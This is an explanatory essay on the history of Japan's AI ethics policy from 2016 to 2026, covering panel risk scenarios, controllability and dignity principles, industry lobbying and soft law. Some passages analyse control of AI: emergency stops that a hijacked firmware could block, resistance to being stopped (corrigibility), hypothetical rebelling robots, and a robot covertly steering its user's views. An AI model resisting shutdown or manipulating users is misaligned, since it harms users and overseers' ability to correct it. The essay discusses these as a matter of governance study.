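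The revision made controllability immediately useful, since developers can act on a weakness in an updating process but have little information to act on with superintelligence. It also shifted the focus from superintelligence to familiar problems in security and the design of automated machines. In the hijacked robot example, the danger comes from a human attacker, and in the car example, it comes from a fault combined with a driver who is out of practice. These examples show that people can lose control of a machine that is not very intelligent, but they don't show whether people could control one more intelligent than themselves. The panel gave no scenario for the more distant danger it had described in April.

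### Robots that demand the vote

Machines have aims of their own in only one of the 20 scenarios, the stage-four case in which abandoned robots demand political rights such as the vote. The panel rated the likelihood as low and the damage as large. It classed the scenario as a risk to democracy, with loss of control as the secondary risk.

The panel wanted experts to assess whether robots could become intelligent enough to make such a demand and, if so, whether they would. To manage the risk, it suggested a register of robots, so that owners could not abandon them, and limits set in advance on developing AI likely to rebel against humans. It also called for everyone concerned to discuss the relationship between robots and people.

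Limits on development are a much stronger measure than the logs, training courses and complaints desks that the panel proposed for most other scenarios. They are also the hardest to apply, because a regulator would have to recognise in advance which AI was likely to rebel, and the panel did not suggest any signs to look for. The proposed limits address rebellion, which is a different and more violent danger than a demand for the vote. People have usually demanded the vote because they wanted a place in a political system.

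The scenario also does not explain how the robots acquired their aims. Matsuo, by then a member of the networking panel, had argued a year earlier that only people give AI its goals. If that is correct, the robots would want the vote only because someone had given them a goal that led to it, and it would make sense to intervene in the design of their goals. If it is wrong, registering the owners would do little to stop robots from forming their own aims. The panel did not choose between these views, and the eight principles, which it repeated in the June report, contain no limit on developing AI that might rebel.

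### What controllability meant in 2016

The growth strategy that the Cabinet revised on 2 June 2016 called for international principles on matters that AI developers should consider, and gave transparency and controllability as its two examples.

The panel's interim report divided the work of making sure that humans could control a system into three parts:

- Risk assessment: developers should assess unintended events that might result from a mixture of AI systems on one network, from changes that users or third parties make to an AI, or from changes that an AI makes to itself.
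- Design: they should look into ways of limiting an AI's abilities and of shaping its motives, and make sure that the parts of a system work consistently together.
- Management: they should consider how to divide control of a system among those involved, and how to isolate an AI by splitting a network into separate virtual networks.

The panel drew its design measures from the literature on superintelligence. It cited *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for ways to limit an AI's abilities. The examples were restricting an AI's access to the outside world and to networks, restricting what it can do, and building in an emergency stop. The panel cited Bostrom again, and a book on the singularity by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, for ways to shape an AI's motives. Developers might set rules and goals, specify how an AI should make value judgements, or design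 its reward function, the score that a learning system tries to maximise.

The panel therefore made more use of ideas about superintelligence than its scenarios suggest. It took methods that Bostrom had discussed for controlling an AI far more intelligent than people and put them into a principle for all networked AI, including household robots. Some of these methods, such as an emergency stop, are also useful on simple machines. But the panel mostly asked developers to consider how such methods might work, because it had no finished techniques to recommend. One line of the list covered goals and reward functions.

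Transparency supported controllability, and the panel paired the two. One of its basic ideals for the Wisdom Network Society was that technology and institutions should secure both. It asked developers to make AI more transparent by avoiding algorithms that nobody can inspect, giving AI some ability to explain itself, and studying ways to record what a system does and translate what it has learned into symbols people can read.

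The June scenarios show why the pairing made sense. The panel listed loss of control as a secondary risk in both scenarios about opacity, one with a poor interface and one with several AI systems operating a single robot. Someone who cannot tell why a robot acted will have trouble deciding whether to stop it and what to repair. Understanding alone is not enough, though, because the driver in the June scenario may know exactly what has gone wrong with the car and still be unable to steer it.

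### The weaker wording of 2017

In 2016, developers were asked to ensure the controllability of AI systems. The network society conference changed this principle in its draft guidelines for developers. OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, the entry on the guidelines in the OECD's collection of national AI policies, gives the new wording in English as "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems."

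According to the conference's summary of the June 2017 draft, paying attention to controllability means that developers should try to verify and validate it in advance. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need it to do. The summary also describes it as desirable for developers to consider, as far as the characteristics of the technology allow, how effectively humans, or other AI systems that people can trust, could supervise the system and deal with problems.

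The conference narrowed transparency in a similar way. It said developers should pay attention to whether people could check a system's inputs and outputs and explain the results of its judgements, within reasonable limits for the technology and its use. It said it did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. An outside engineer could therefore test how a system behaved without being able to inspect how it worked. Such testing can find many faults, but it gives less assurance about situations the engineer has not tried.

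The conference treated AI that could stop or disconnect other AI as a subject for future research. It therefore asked developers to consider whether supervision worked even though part of the technology for it did not yet exist.

The 2017 version had some advantages over the earlier one. A developer can carry out checks before release, whereas a promise that humans will always control a system may be impossible to keep. The conference also wanted to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers or favouring one technology over another. The drawback was that developers needed to provide for supervision only as far as their technology allowed, so their duty was lightest where the technology was hardest to control.

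### No test of control

Neither version states how a developer, a customer or an official could tell whether a system was controllable. Advance verification does not solve this problem, because the principle gives engineers no specification to verify against. It does not state how quickly a person must be able to stop a system, under what conditions the stop must work, or how often it may fail.

The panel's scenarios show why these details matter. A robot with an emergency stop may pass every factory test, but if the stop command runs through the firmware, an attacker who has taken over the firmware may be able to block it. A stop that cuts the power through a separate circuit would be more reliable, but the principle treats both designs alike. If the system chooses its own actions, testers would also have to establish that it does not resist being stopped, a property AI safety researchers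 call corrigibility.

A self-driving car's steering wheel and brakes may work perfectly while the person expected to take over is out of practice. An engineer who tested only the car would find it controllable, even though nobody could control it on the road. A useful test would have to include the people who are supposed to take over, with the training and time they would have in practice.

It is also unclear who must have control of a machine on a network. A robot's owner, its manufacturer and the company that runs its cloud service might each be able to stop it, or might send it conflicting instructions. The panel asked in 2016 how to divide control but offered no answer. Stopping a machine may do harm if other people or machines depend on it, so a test would also need to check whether it can stop safely. If another AI supervises the machine, as the 2017 draft allowed, somebody would first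 have to decide what makes that AI trustworthy.

There are good reasons to keep numbers out of a general principle. A stopping time that suits a car would be meaningless for a lending program, and limits written in 2016 would soon have been out of date. The conference expected standards bodies to publish recommended models and developers to share what worked. It could still have asked each developer to state in advance who could stop a system and in what circumstances, and then to demonstrate it. Outsiders could then have checked those claims without a single standard for every kind of AI. In May 2023, nearly six years after the conference released the draft, the OECD's entry for the guidelines still listed them as not evaluated.

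## Human dignity and a human-centred society

Being able to stop a machine is of limited use to people whose wishes the machine has already shaped. For example, the owner of a household robot may never think to switch it off, despite being free to do so, because the robot selects the news the owner hears. The networking panel treated this as a problem of dignity and autonomy, meaning people's standing as persons and their ability to decide for themselves.

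In April 2016 the panel listed two threats to these values, according to the communications ministry's outline of the interim report. An AI network system might manipulate people's decisions in ways they cannot see. AI more intelligent than humans might also unsettle a human-centred system of values.

An investigator could in principle find out who was covertly manipulated and how, but it is harder to say who suffers when human-centred values weaken. The concern that AI could weaken them also seems to rest on the idea that people have special standing because they are the most intelligent beings. On many accounts, dignity does not depend on intelligence, so a newborn baby has as much of it as a professor. On those accounts, a very clever machine might hurt people's pride but would not reduce their dignity.

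### The steering robot and the recreated person

In one of the panel's two June 2016 scenarios for dignity and autonomy, a robot manipulates its user's decisions by controlling the information the user takes in. The ministry's outline of the June report rates the likelihood of this as medium and the damage as large. It lists harm to democracy as the secondary risk, presumably because the same method would work on voters.

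The panel wanted experts to assess how likely robots were to intervene in people's judgements, and how deeply. It proposed that developers choose indicators while designing a system, and that someone monitor AI's influence on individual decisions and educate the public about it. It did not suggest what the indicators should measure. Any useful assistant has to select information, and the robot's records may not show whether a selection was helpful or manipulative.

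In the other scenario, a robot recreates a dead person from genes and other material. This is only loosely connected to the threat from superior intelligence, since such a robot need not be more intelligent than humans, but it blurs the line between a person and a thing. The panel rated the likelihood as low and the damage as "uncertain", adding that the answer involved a value judgement. No other damage rating among the 20 scenarios has such a note.

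The panel proposed surveys of public attitudes to artefacts that resemble human clones but are not made of flesh. It also wanted a debate, before anyone built one, on whether to ban them in principle or to permit them and regulate afterwards. This was a candid response, because data about such robots could not establish whether they were wrong. But the panel could have gone further by asking who would be wronged. If a robot would wrong a dead person it resembles, that person's consent during life might settle the matter, and if it would wrong bereaved relatives, a rule against exploiting them might be enough. Only a wrong to people in general would justify a complete ban.

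The debate began sooner than the panel expected. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University described it in the ministry's journal, in *The True Nature of AI Threat Theories and the Coexistence of People and AI* (Kurihara, 2021). His example was "AI Misora Hibari", a recreation at the end of 2019 of a famous singer who had died in 1989. Its makers worked from recordings and did not need genes or a robot.

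### Nudges and the ethics principle

In the eight draft principles, dignity came under the principle of ethics. The full June report listed two tasks for developers under this principle: to consider how to build moral rules into AI, and to consider how to respect dignity and autonomy when connecting a human brain to AI. Neither task covers a robot that controls what its user learns.

Under the principle of user assistance, the panel recommended that AI systems use nudges to help people choose rationally. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. The panel said developers should study default settings, feedback, and the best moment to give a nudge.

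A nudge can work without the user noticing it, so the panel was recommending a method that it had treated as a danger in its own scenario. The two positions are compatible if there is a test for telling assistance from manipulation. The criteria could include whether the system discloses the nudge to users, whether they can turn it off, and whether it serves their aims or the company's. The panel's list of tasks contains no such test.

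### The society the panel wanted

The panel also used dignity as an ideal for society. The name "Wisdom Network Society" draws on a distinction between two Japanese words, both pronounced *chi*. One means knowledge and information, which earlier government plans had put at the centre of the future society. The other means wisdom, which the panel's interim report defines as the human ability to deal with things by applying intelligence to data, information and knowledge. In this scheme, intelligence is the function of analysing data to produce more data, which AI can perform, while wisdom remains a human ability. People would use AI networks to connect their wisdom and cooperate across distances in every field.

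The panel set out eight basic ideas for this society:

1. Everyone shares in the benefits of AI networks.
2. People use them as autonomous individuals with human dignity, and so feel prosperous and happy.
3. Innovative research and fair competition provide a variety of advanced systems.
4. Technology and institutions secure controllability and transparency.
5. Many kinds of stakeholder take part democratically in decisions about AI networks.
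6. Physical space and cyberspace are in harmony.
7. Cooperation across distances keeps local communities lively.
8. Humanity solves global problems through international cooperation.

In June the panel used a point of Japanese grammar to explain what it meant by putting people at the centre. It had described the last stage of AI networking neutrally, as one in which "humans and AI network systems coexist". For the Wisdom Network Society, it deliberately changed one particle to make humans the subject, so that humans coexist with AI networks by their own efforts. The panel expected coexistence to come about with the technology, but thought people would have to work to direct it.

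In a footnote to the June report, the panel also considered how the ideal could fail. It imagined people so closely linked through the network that they stopped pursuing happiness individually and their ideas of it converged. It observed that this would call into question a social order in which each person pursues happiness on their own responsibility. The scenario involves no attacker or faulty machine, and everyone in it might be content. The footnote is one of the panel's clearest accounts of why autonomy matters even when people are comfortable.

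### Work, stronger bodies and happiness

Much of the June report's discussion of human life concerns work. The panel expected AI to become technically capable of doing intellectual jobs as well as routine ones such as bookkeeping. It expected people to keep work that needed creativity, management or hospitality. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, told the panel that for the time being people were losing jobs to others who used AI well, not to AI itself. But he also said that inequality might widen and that wages might become too low to live on. Shinya Ouchi, a labour lawyer at Kobe University, expected companies to send more tasks to self-employed workers. Japanese labour law would then protect fewer people, because it was built around permanent employees working under a company's direction.

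Some participants answered that society should stop judging people by their jobs. Tomohiro Inoue, an economist on the panel, proposed a "post-labour society" in which machines produce goods and people do only creative work. People might spend their time on philosophy and politics, like the citizens of ancient Greece or the nobles of Japan's Heian period (eighth to twelfth century). Those leisured classes lived on the labour of slaves and peasants. Machines could take over that labour, but the comparison leaves open who would own the machines. The panel discussed one partial answer, an unconditional basic income for everyone. It noted that this might give people more leisure and let them start businesses without fear of failure, but that the state would have to fund it. It recommended further study.

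The panel's forecast for the human body led to questions about dignity. The panel welcomed restoring abilities, for instance with better artificial limbs for disabled people, but thought that extending the abilities of healthy people raised bioethical problems. If natural humans came to live alongside cyborgs and lifelike robots, people would have to ask what a human being is. If computers could store and copy the contents of a brain, people might have to reconsider what counts as death.

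The panel concluded that ideas of the human would change in many ways, but that society should respect human dignity and individual autonomy as an unchanging value. This conclusion does not show how to keep that commitment. The panel offered no criterion for who counts as human, and without one a society cannot know whose dignity it has promised to respect.

Because AI networks were supposed to make people happier, the panel also considered how to measure whether they did. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out housework, volunteering and the value of free online services, and does not show how income is distributed. It also rises when people spend more because their lives have become worse. The panel collected six alternatives, including the OECD's Better Life Index, Bhutan's Gross National Happiness with its 72 indicators, and the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Sen's approach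 judges welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as moving about, reading or taking part in society.

The panel adopted none of the six and asked for more work on a measure that would balance subjective and objective evidence and reflect whether a society makes decisions fairly. One participant remarked that an abnormally happy society would make one suspect that somebody was controlling it. A robot that steers its users could raise their reported satisfaction while reducing their autonomy. Sen's approach would be more likely to detect this loss, provided its list of abilities included forming one's own opinions.

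### The Cabinet Office's case studies

Yuko Harayama's advisory board at the Cabinet Office reached similar questions by working through particular cases. According to a Cabinet Office paper of case studies, the board chose four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance), and conversation and communication. For each field, it described a likely near future, then looked for ethical, legal, economic, social, educational and research issues and illustrated them with concrete scenes.

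The mobility case describes a near future with fewer accidents caused by failing judgement, shared cars that help elderly people in remote areas, and cheaper deliveries by drone. The first ethical issue is whom a self-driving car should protect when it cannot keep everyone safe. In the board's example, a person in their sixties is riding through town when a boy, apparently in his teens, runs out from behind a utility pole. The engineers who write the car's rules must decide in advance what it will do. If they let it compare the two people's ages, they accept that one life can be worth more than another, which many people would consider a violation of dignity.

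The board's final report, in March 2017, included a concern close to the networking panel's, that AI might manipulate people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour without their knowledge, or rank and sort them. Ranking is a separate danger, because a lender or employer can sort applicants without influencing the applicants' decisions. The board may not have reached this view independently, since it could draw on the panel's work. For its part, the secretariat of the network society conference proposed in December 2016 to use the board's cases in its own assessment of AI's effects and risks.

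### The Social Principles of 2019

In March 2019, the government adopted these ideas at ministerial level in the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which a council had drafted. The *Social Principles* start from three basic values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under dignity, they warn against a society that depends too much on AI, or that uses AI to control human behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience. They call for people to use AI as a tool to develop their abilities, be more creative and do challenging work.

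Seven principles follow from the three values:

1. Human-centric: the use of AI must not infringe fundamental human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy: people should have a real part in managing their personal data.
4. Security: society should balance benefits against risks and avoid relying on one or a few kinds of AI.
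5. Fair competition: no country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not discriminate unjustly, and people should receive suitable explanations of its use.
7. Innovation: researchers should cooperate across borders, and the government should remove regulatory obstacles.

Dignity is the first value but has no principle of its own. The word appears in the privacy principle, which protects a person's "freedom, dignity or equality", and in the fairness principle. The human-centric principle overlaps with the value of dignity by opposing over-dependence and manipulation. That innovation is one of the seven principles gives some support to the criticism that Japan's AI ethics served industrial policy.

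In April 2016 the networking panel had described the danger as an AI network system that manipulated people, but in 2019 the council described it as people misusing AI to manipulate others. The council's wording makes it easier to assign responsibility, but it fits less well where nobody intends the manipulation, as when a system learns by itself that alarming news keeps its users' attention. The council also dropped any mention of the threat that superior machine intelligence would unsettle human-centred values, and described AI as a tool throughout. It took the position that Yutaka Matsuo had defended in 2015, that humans must decide what AI is for.

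The council addressed the principles mainly to legislators and public authorities. It expected developers and businesses to write and follow their own principles on the same basis, and it wanted international agreement on these to remain non-binding.

### Dignity in the guidelines for users

The communications ministry's network society conference included draft principles for users of AI in its *Report 2018* (2018) and published the final AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. One of the guidelines' ten principles is that users should respect human dignity and individual autonomy when they use AI systems or services.

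The conference's explanation of this principle is more practical than the panel's ethics principle of 2016. The conference asks users to bear in mind that AI may manipulate people's decisions and emotions, and that people may come to depend on it too much. It says that anyone who connects AI to a human brain or body should consult bioethics debates. It also says that a business that uses AI for profiling (inferring a person's character or likely conduct from data) should consider the disadvantages to the people it profiles.

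The conference thus included covert manipulation in a principle three years after the panel had named it as a threat. But it addressed this principle to users, who often cannot see how a service selects what it shows them. A company that runs an AI service for customers can act on the warning, while a person at home can do little more than be suspicious.

### What dignity rules out

These texts are all soft law, so none of them forbids anything. But if the principle of dignity is to guide conduct, some uses of AI should violate it even though privacy, safety and consumer rules would allow them.

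In many of the panels' examples, calling an act an offence against dignity may show why it matters, but it adds no new prohibition. Privacy law can deal with the profiling of an individual, safety rules with a dangerous brain implant, and consumer law with a robot that deceives its owner into buying something.

The robot that controls its user's information is a better example. It might select true news stories so that its user gradually adopts its maker's political views, yet sell nothing, injure nobody and pass no data to anyone. The other three kinds of rule would hardly apply, but the robot would directly violate a principle of autonomy. Legislators can turn such a principle into law, although they need to set limits. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

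Japan's personal information law protects living people, so it offers little protection to a dead person recreated as a robot. A 2000 Japanese law makes it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo in a womb, and lists the protection of human dignity among its purposes. This precedent existed when the panel compared the robot to a clone, but the panel left open whether the same reasoning applied to a machine.

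Over-dependence on AI is the hardest case because dignity and autonomy can conflict. A person may freely choose to let AI make most of their decisions. Respect for autonomy suggests leaving them alone, but the council's idea of a dignified life suggests discouraging them. In the June report, members of the networking panel raised but did not answer related questions, including how much of a child's upbringing parents should leave to AI and whether AI should make decisions about life and death. Dignity is therefore most useful as an argument against hidden influence, where it agrees with autonomy, and gives much less guidance about choices people make openly.

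### Constitution, Europe or culture

The 2019 human-centric principle gives direct evidence of a constitutional origin, since it refers to the fundamental human rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards". Article 13 of Japan's constitution requires the state to respect people as individuals and protects their right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The networking panel's footnote about people who stop pursuing happiness for themselves closely resembles this article. The footnote does not cite the constitution, but the panel's members included constitutional lawyers. The constitution is not a purely national source, since American occupation officials drafted much of it in 1946 and the phrase about happiness comes from the American Declaration of Independence.

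The panel's references show European influence. When it called dignity and autonomy an unchanging value, it cited the 2014 guidelines of RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, on the need to consider both when people use technology to extend their abilities. Its wording also suggests this influence. The panel wrote of "human dignity", the term in Germany's constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas Japan's constitution refers to the dignity of the individual, in an article on marriage and the family. The wording is not conclusive evidence, because Japanese legislators had used similar language in the cloning law. The network society conference also drew on international law, asking developers in its 2017 guidelines to take account of international human rights and humanitarian law.

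The case for a distinctively Japanese origin of the panel's principles is weak. Commentators often claim that Shinto, Buddhism or robot comics have made Japanese people more willing to accept machines as companions. Even if they have, public attitudes would not show where a government panel found its principles. The claim also fits badly with the panel's fear that clever machines would unsettle human-centred values, which assumes that Japanese society has such values and should worry about losing them.

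The panel defined wisdom as the end of a sequence that begins with data, a common scheme in information science, and cited a dictionary of information studies and works on the philosophy of information, although its word for wisdom also has a long history in Japanese Buddhism. Inoue paired his Heian nobles with the ancient Greeks. Under the council's privacy principle, people should balance the use and protection of data in light of "the cultural background and common understanding of society". Societies can therefore apply the principle differently, but it includes no claim that respect for dignity is peculiar to Japan.

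## The dispute in Japan over guidelines for developers

Companies and engineers would have to do most of the work these principles called for, and some of them objected. Before drafting its guidelines for developers, the network society conference published a list of the points it intended to cover and invited comments. Much of the argument that followed was about whether a government should advise AI developers at all while the technology was still developing.

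### The case for leaving developers alone

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a lobby for internet and other new businesses, sent the ministry its views on 31 January 2017. It argued that AI innovation needs a free and open environment, and warned that encouraging developers to provide information, or third parties to certify AI systems, could deter developers. It also wanted the ministry to deal with privacy when people use a system, not while engineers are developing it.

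JANE's English summary gives these conclusions without the reasoning, but there are good arguments for them. The networking panel had admitted that officials had no record from which to estimate the new risks, so any precaution they recommended would be partly a guess. Paperwork costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Hitachi, and a foreign rival could ignore a Japanese guideline. As for privacy, the engineers who train an image-recognition program may not know whether a customer will use it to count cars or to identify faces. This last argument is weaker if the engineers train the program on personal records, because the user cannot easily remove them afterward.

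Making the guidelines voluntary does not fully answer the objection. Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, examined the July 2017 draft in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (Kozuka, 2018). The conference had recommended that developers check the controllability and safety of their systems in advance, and Kozuka observed that a lawyer might see possible liability if a developer neglected to do so. A court deciding whether a company was careless could well look to an official guideline for what a careful company does, so developers could have reason to follow the guidelines even though no law required them to.

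JANE wanted the ministry to give more attention to public acceptance and to the economic and social gaps that AI might cause. It also thought that the Wisdom Network Society would need an alternative AI network system, presumably as a fallback.

### Which systems count as AI

JANE also said the ministry should explain how AI differs from existing information systems, even if nobody could define AI precisely. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that applies deep learning to industry, developed this objection much further in an opinion of 7 May 2018. The company addressed the opinion to the Cabinet Office's council on human-centric AI, but took one of its main examples from the communications ministry's draft.

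"Artificial intelligence", the company wrote, was originally the name of a research field, and the contents of the field keep changing. Early researchers worked on search and on parsing sentences, and programmers now treat both as ordinary computing. When people use the term for a kind of system instead, they may mean any of three things:

- General-purpose AI that can solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Nobody yet saw a technical path to it, so its existence was a hypothesis.
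- Information systems in general.
- Systems built with statistical machine learning, including deep learning. Engineers develop these from examples instead of writing out every rule, and need new methods for building and running them.

The company objected that the risks, the benefits and the right strategy for Japan could differ in each case. People who apply conclusions about one kind of system to another may lose benefits or overlook real risks.

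The company illustrated the first meaning with a short story by a ministry team about family life in the 2030s, with a humanlike robot in the home. It argued that because such stories are easy to discuss, they can draw attention away from risks that might really occur. The same criticism applies to some of the networking panel's scenarios, since the panel had chosen robots partly because people can picture them.

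In the ministry's 2017 draft, the conference defined "AI software" as software that can change its own output or program in the course of use, by learning from data, information or knowledge. Preferred Networks pointed out that such software is commonplace. A Japanese typing program, for example, converts phonetic characters into Chinese ones and moves a user's past choices up the list of suggestions. Under the definition, its developers should consider human supervision and whether they can explain the program's judgements. The company concluded that if the conference meant to include such programs, it should drop the word "AI" and write principles for information systems in general.

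The definition may also be too narrow. Read literally, it leaves out programs that no longer change in use once engineers have trained them. Many deep learning systems work this way, and one that reads medical scans can do far more harm than a typing program.

But the company's other example of ordinary software partly supports the conference. The company noted that online shops and social networks adjust their behaviour to each user's tastes to maximise revenue. This is close to the hidden steering that the networking panel had feared, and a definition limited to advanced machine learning might miss it. A better solution would have been to sort systems by what they can do to people, and to ask little or nothing of the developers of typing programs.

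Preferred Networks was on the conference's draft membership list in October 2016. Nobody from the company was on the membership lists for the conference or its two subcommittees in the June 2017 outline. The lists include no reason for the change, and the company did not mention it in its 2018 opinion.

### Manufacturers who wanted a legal safety net

The electronics industry took a different position from JANE. Its trade association, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), published *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* on 31 May 2018. ("Society 5.0" is the government's name for a future society that merges physical space and cyberspace.) JEITA's first recommendation was that people should use AI actively. But it accepted that a product that keeps learning after it is sold may make judgements that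 harm users in ways they did not expect, and it asked for a legal system that could serve as a safety net.

JEITA also held that providers remain responsible for a product after they sell it. It said they should keep improving safety while people use the product, and should supply systems that record and monitor unnatural behaviour. An attachment suggested recording what AI systems learn and how they negotiate and coordinate with one another, which would have fit the networking panel's aims. The attachment also listed unsettled legal questions, such as how to divide liability between providers and users, and whether an AI should be able to make a contract as a legal person.

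The association wanted any law Japan adopted to be compatible with law abroad, so it was not asking for strict national rules. Still, its request shows that not all Japanese companies saw law as an obstacle to innovation. A manufacturer that cannot tell who will pay for an accident has trouble buying insurance or setting a price, and a voluntary guideline does not help with that.

### Soft law as reassurance

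Susumu Hirano, who led the conference's subcommittee on development principles, had defended soft law on 12 January 2017, nearly three weeks before JANE sent in its views. He distinguished what engineers are able to do from what they are allowed to do. He acknowledged that engineers might distrust lawyers, and quoted a remark by Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, that engineers make the pie larger while lawyers only decide how to carve it.

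Hirano answered that people already feared AI that nobody could control, predict or see into, as well as mass unemployment and a singularity in about 2045. He argued that somebody had to persuade them to accept AI, and that soft law could help. On this view, guidelines help developers, because a frightened public might otherwise reject their products or demand much stricter rules. The argument follows from his warning to the networking panel in 2016 about robot accidents.

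He offered no evidence that guidelines calm people, and few members of the public read them. Guidelines could also calm people indirectly by preventing some frightening accidents, but only if developers change what they do. If the public feels reassured and developers change nothing, the guidelines have made people trust systems that are no safer.

Kozuka found the same reasoning elsewhere in Japanese policy and called it "state-induced self-regulation". Where officials fear that an early law would stifle a technology, they encourage the industry to regulate itself, partly to win public trust. He suggested that the guidelines could also give developers a "safe harbour". A company that had followed them would not escape liability, but could show that it had not acted from a bad motive. The same guidelines could count against a careless developer in court, which was the legal risk he had identified.

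The drafters also had a more practical reason for keeping the principles general. One of them told the researcher James Wright in an interview that the members disagreed about control (*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, 2023). Some computer scientists thought people would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that people must control it. The drafters chose an abstract, soft-law approach that both sides could accept. This helps to explain why the principle of controllability includes no test, since a test would have forced the members to decide whether control was possible.

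### What the consultation changed

The conference replied to the main comments in an annex to its 2017 report. The draft guidelines show which of JANE's objections the conference accommodated.

| JANE's view, January 2017 | The conference's draft, June and July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Innovation needs a free and open environment | Non-binding guidelines that favour no technology and place no excessive burden on developers |
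| Explain how AI differs from existing systems | A definition that also covers much ordinary software |
| Asking developers for information may discourage them | Explanations within reasonable limits, with respect for trade secrets and no expectation that developers disclose algorithms, source code or training data |
| So may third-party certification | Standards bodies to publish recommended models; no certification scheme in the outline |
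| Deal with privacy at the point of use | Developers to assess privacy risks in advance and take measures throughout development |

JANE thus got much of what it wanted on burdens and disclosure, but little on privacy or the definition. Developers also still had one demanding task. Kozuka read the principle of transparency to mean that if a system learned to do harm after its release, its developer would need to have made it possible to check how the system had learned.

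The conference stated in the July text, with "NOT" in capitals, that treating the guidelines as a step towards regulation was not appropriate. It offered them as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" and left detailed rules to separate discussions in each sector. The consultation probably made this statement more emphatic, but the policy cannot have originated there, because Hirano was already defending it before JANE wrote. The conference's forum on 13 and 14 March 2017, with participants from Japan, the United States and Europe, also leaned towards a non-regulatory and non-binding approach, according to the conference's outline.

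### The charge of ethics for show

Other critics thought the guidelines asked for too little. Wright described Japan's approach as "ethics-washing on a national scale". Ethics-washing means adopting ethical principles to look responsible while putting off regulation. He based the charge on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and on interviews with three members of the expert committees.

Wright argued that the government's principles define few of their main terms and include no means of enforcement. He thought officials cared less about the content than about being early, which would let Japan claim to lead the world, above all to its own public. He also saw the national AI strategy of June 2019 as a bargain in which the government promised to remove legal and policy obstacles immediately and companies were to follow the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* voluntarily.

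Kozuka's reading of the 2017 draft supports part of this. The drafters carefully avoided the question of liability and did not discuss what should happen if a developer failed to build in safety, security or privacy. Kozuka also noticed that the emphasis on explanation might let a developer claim to have done enough by explaining how a system works, leaving the user to bear the risk of whatever it does. He rejected that conclusion because accountability for a result involves more than a duty to explain it.

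*Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, is more sympathetic, but it gives the critics further evidence that the principles served industrial policy. It treats the *Social Principles* as a plan to achieve dignity, inclusion and sustainability through AI, rather than to protect them by restricting its use. Governments can have good grounds for such a plan, but it gives officials little reason to tell a company to stop.

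A member of the council that wrote the *Social Principles* told Wright that the council had considered a principle against developing or using AI for military purposes, in line with Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. Most members hesitated to put something so political into an official document, and the council dropped the restriction so that the other governments Japan hoped to persuade could agree to the text.

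Wright's other main complaint was that officials placed both the dangers of AI and the remedies in the future, and so neglected present discrimination. He cited a finding by Arisa Ema, a member of the conference's subcommittees, that only 13.8 per cent of the people who wrote the *Social Principles* were women, although the text describes a future society without gender barriers. In industry, Preferred Networks had similarly warned that fiction distracts people from real risks.

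This description of the communications ministry's panels is only partly fair. The networking panel set half of its scenarios at the stage where AI systems work alone. In 2017 the conference asked developers to prevent unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in training data, which was already a problem. Kozuka gave a reason to doubt that the guidelines were only a favour to industry. He argued that the conference could start from a vision of a good society, instead of a compromise among interested parties, because it was informal and stood at some distance from the ministry's policy bureaus. That vision may have been sincere, but this does not resolve the point about enforcement.

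Wright's interviews also bear on the suspicion that the ministry found risk in networks because it was responsible for networks. One interviewee attributed the phrase "AI network society" to a "political struggle between three ministries" over which should be in charge of AI. AI would belong to the economy ministry as an industry and to the science ministry as a technology, so the communications ministry stressed the network. Another interviewee traced the phrase to a Japanese way of thinking that does not separate subject and object. The first explanation fits the ministry's terms of reference better, though it rests on one person's account.

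### The Hiroshima AI Process

The 2017 dispute was partly about what voluntary rules would do, and later events provide some evidence. The largest test began in 2023, when Japan again held the G7 presidency. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and at the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders started a series of talks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) reports that by December 2023 the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code recommends that they identify and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and invest in security. It is voluntary, but the G7 later added a way for outsiders to see what companies do to follow it, which the 2017 guidelines had lacked.

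This reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire with yes-or-no and open questions, and the OECD publishes every answer on its website. It published the answers of 19 companies in April. By July the list had 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Seven of the 20 were Japanese, including Preferred Networks and Rakuten.

Supporters of soft law can reasonably count this as a modest success, since the leading American laboratories answered questions that Japan had helped to write, and a Japanese statute might not have achieved that. The list included a South Korean preparatory school but not Meta or any Chinese developer. The companies' own staff write the answers, so the framework shows what a company is willing to say publicly about its precautions. That makes it harder for a company to adopt principles and then do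 nothing, because journalists and former employees can dispute a false answer.

### The merged guidelines of 2024

In Japan, the two ministries held a month of public consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business before publishing them in April 2024, and kept them voluntary. The economy ministry's August 2024 slides show that the new guidelines were much more practical than the 2017 principles. They give separate advice to those who develop AI, provide it as a service or use it in business, and add checklists, worksheets and a worked example about software that screens job applicants.

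This partly addresses the old complaint about definitions. A company can find the advice for its own role, match its precautions to the size of the risk, and consult additional items from the Hiroshima process if it handles advanced AI. But panel members still saw a need to clarify ambiguous terms such as "learning", which readers might misunderstand, according to the ministries' slides of March 2026.

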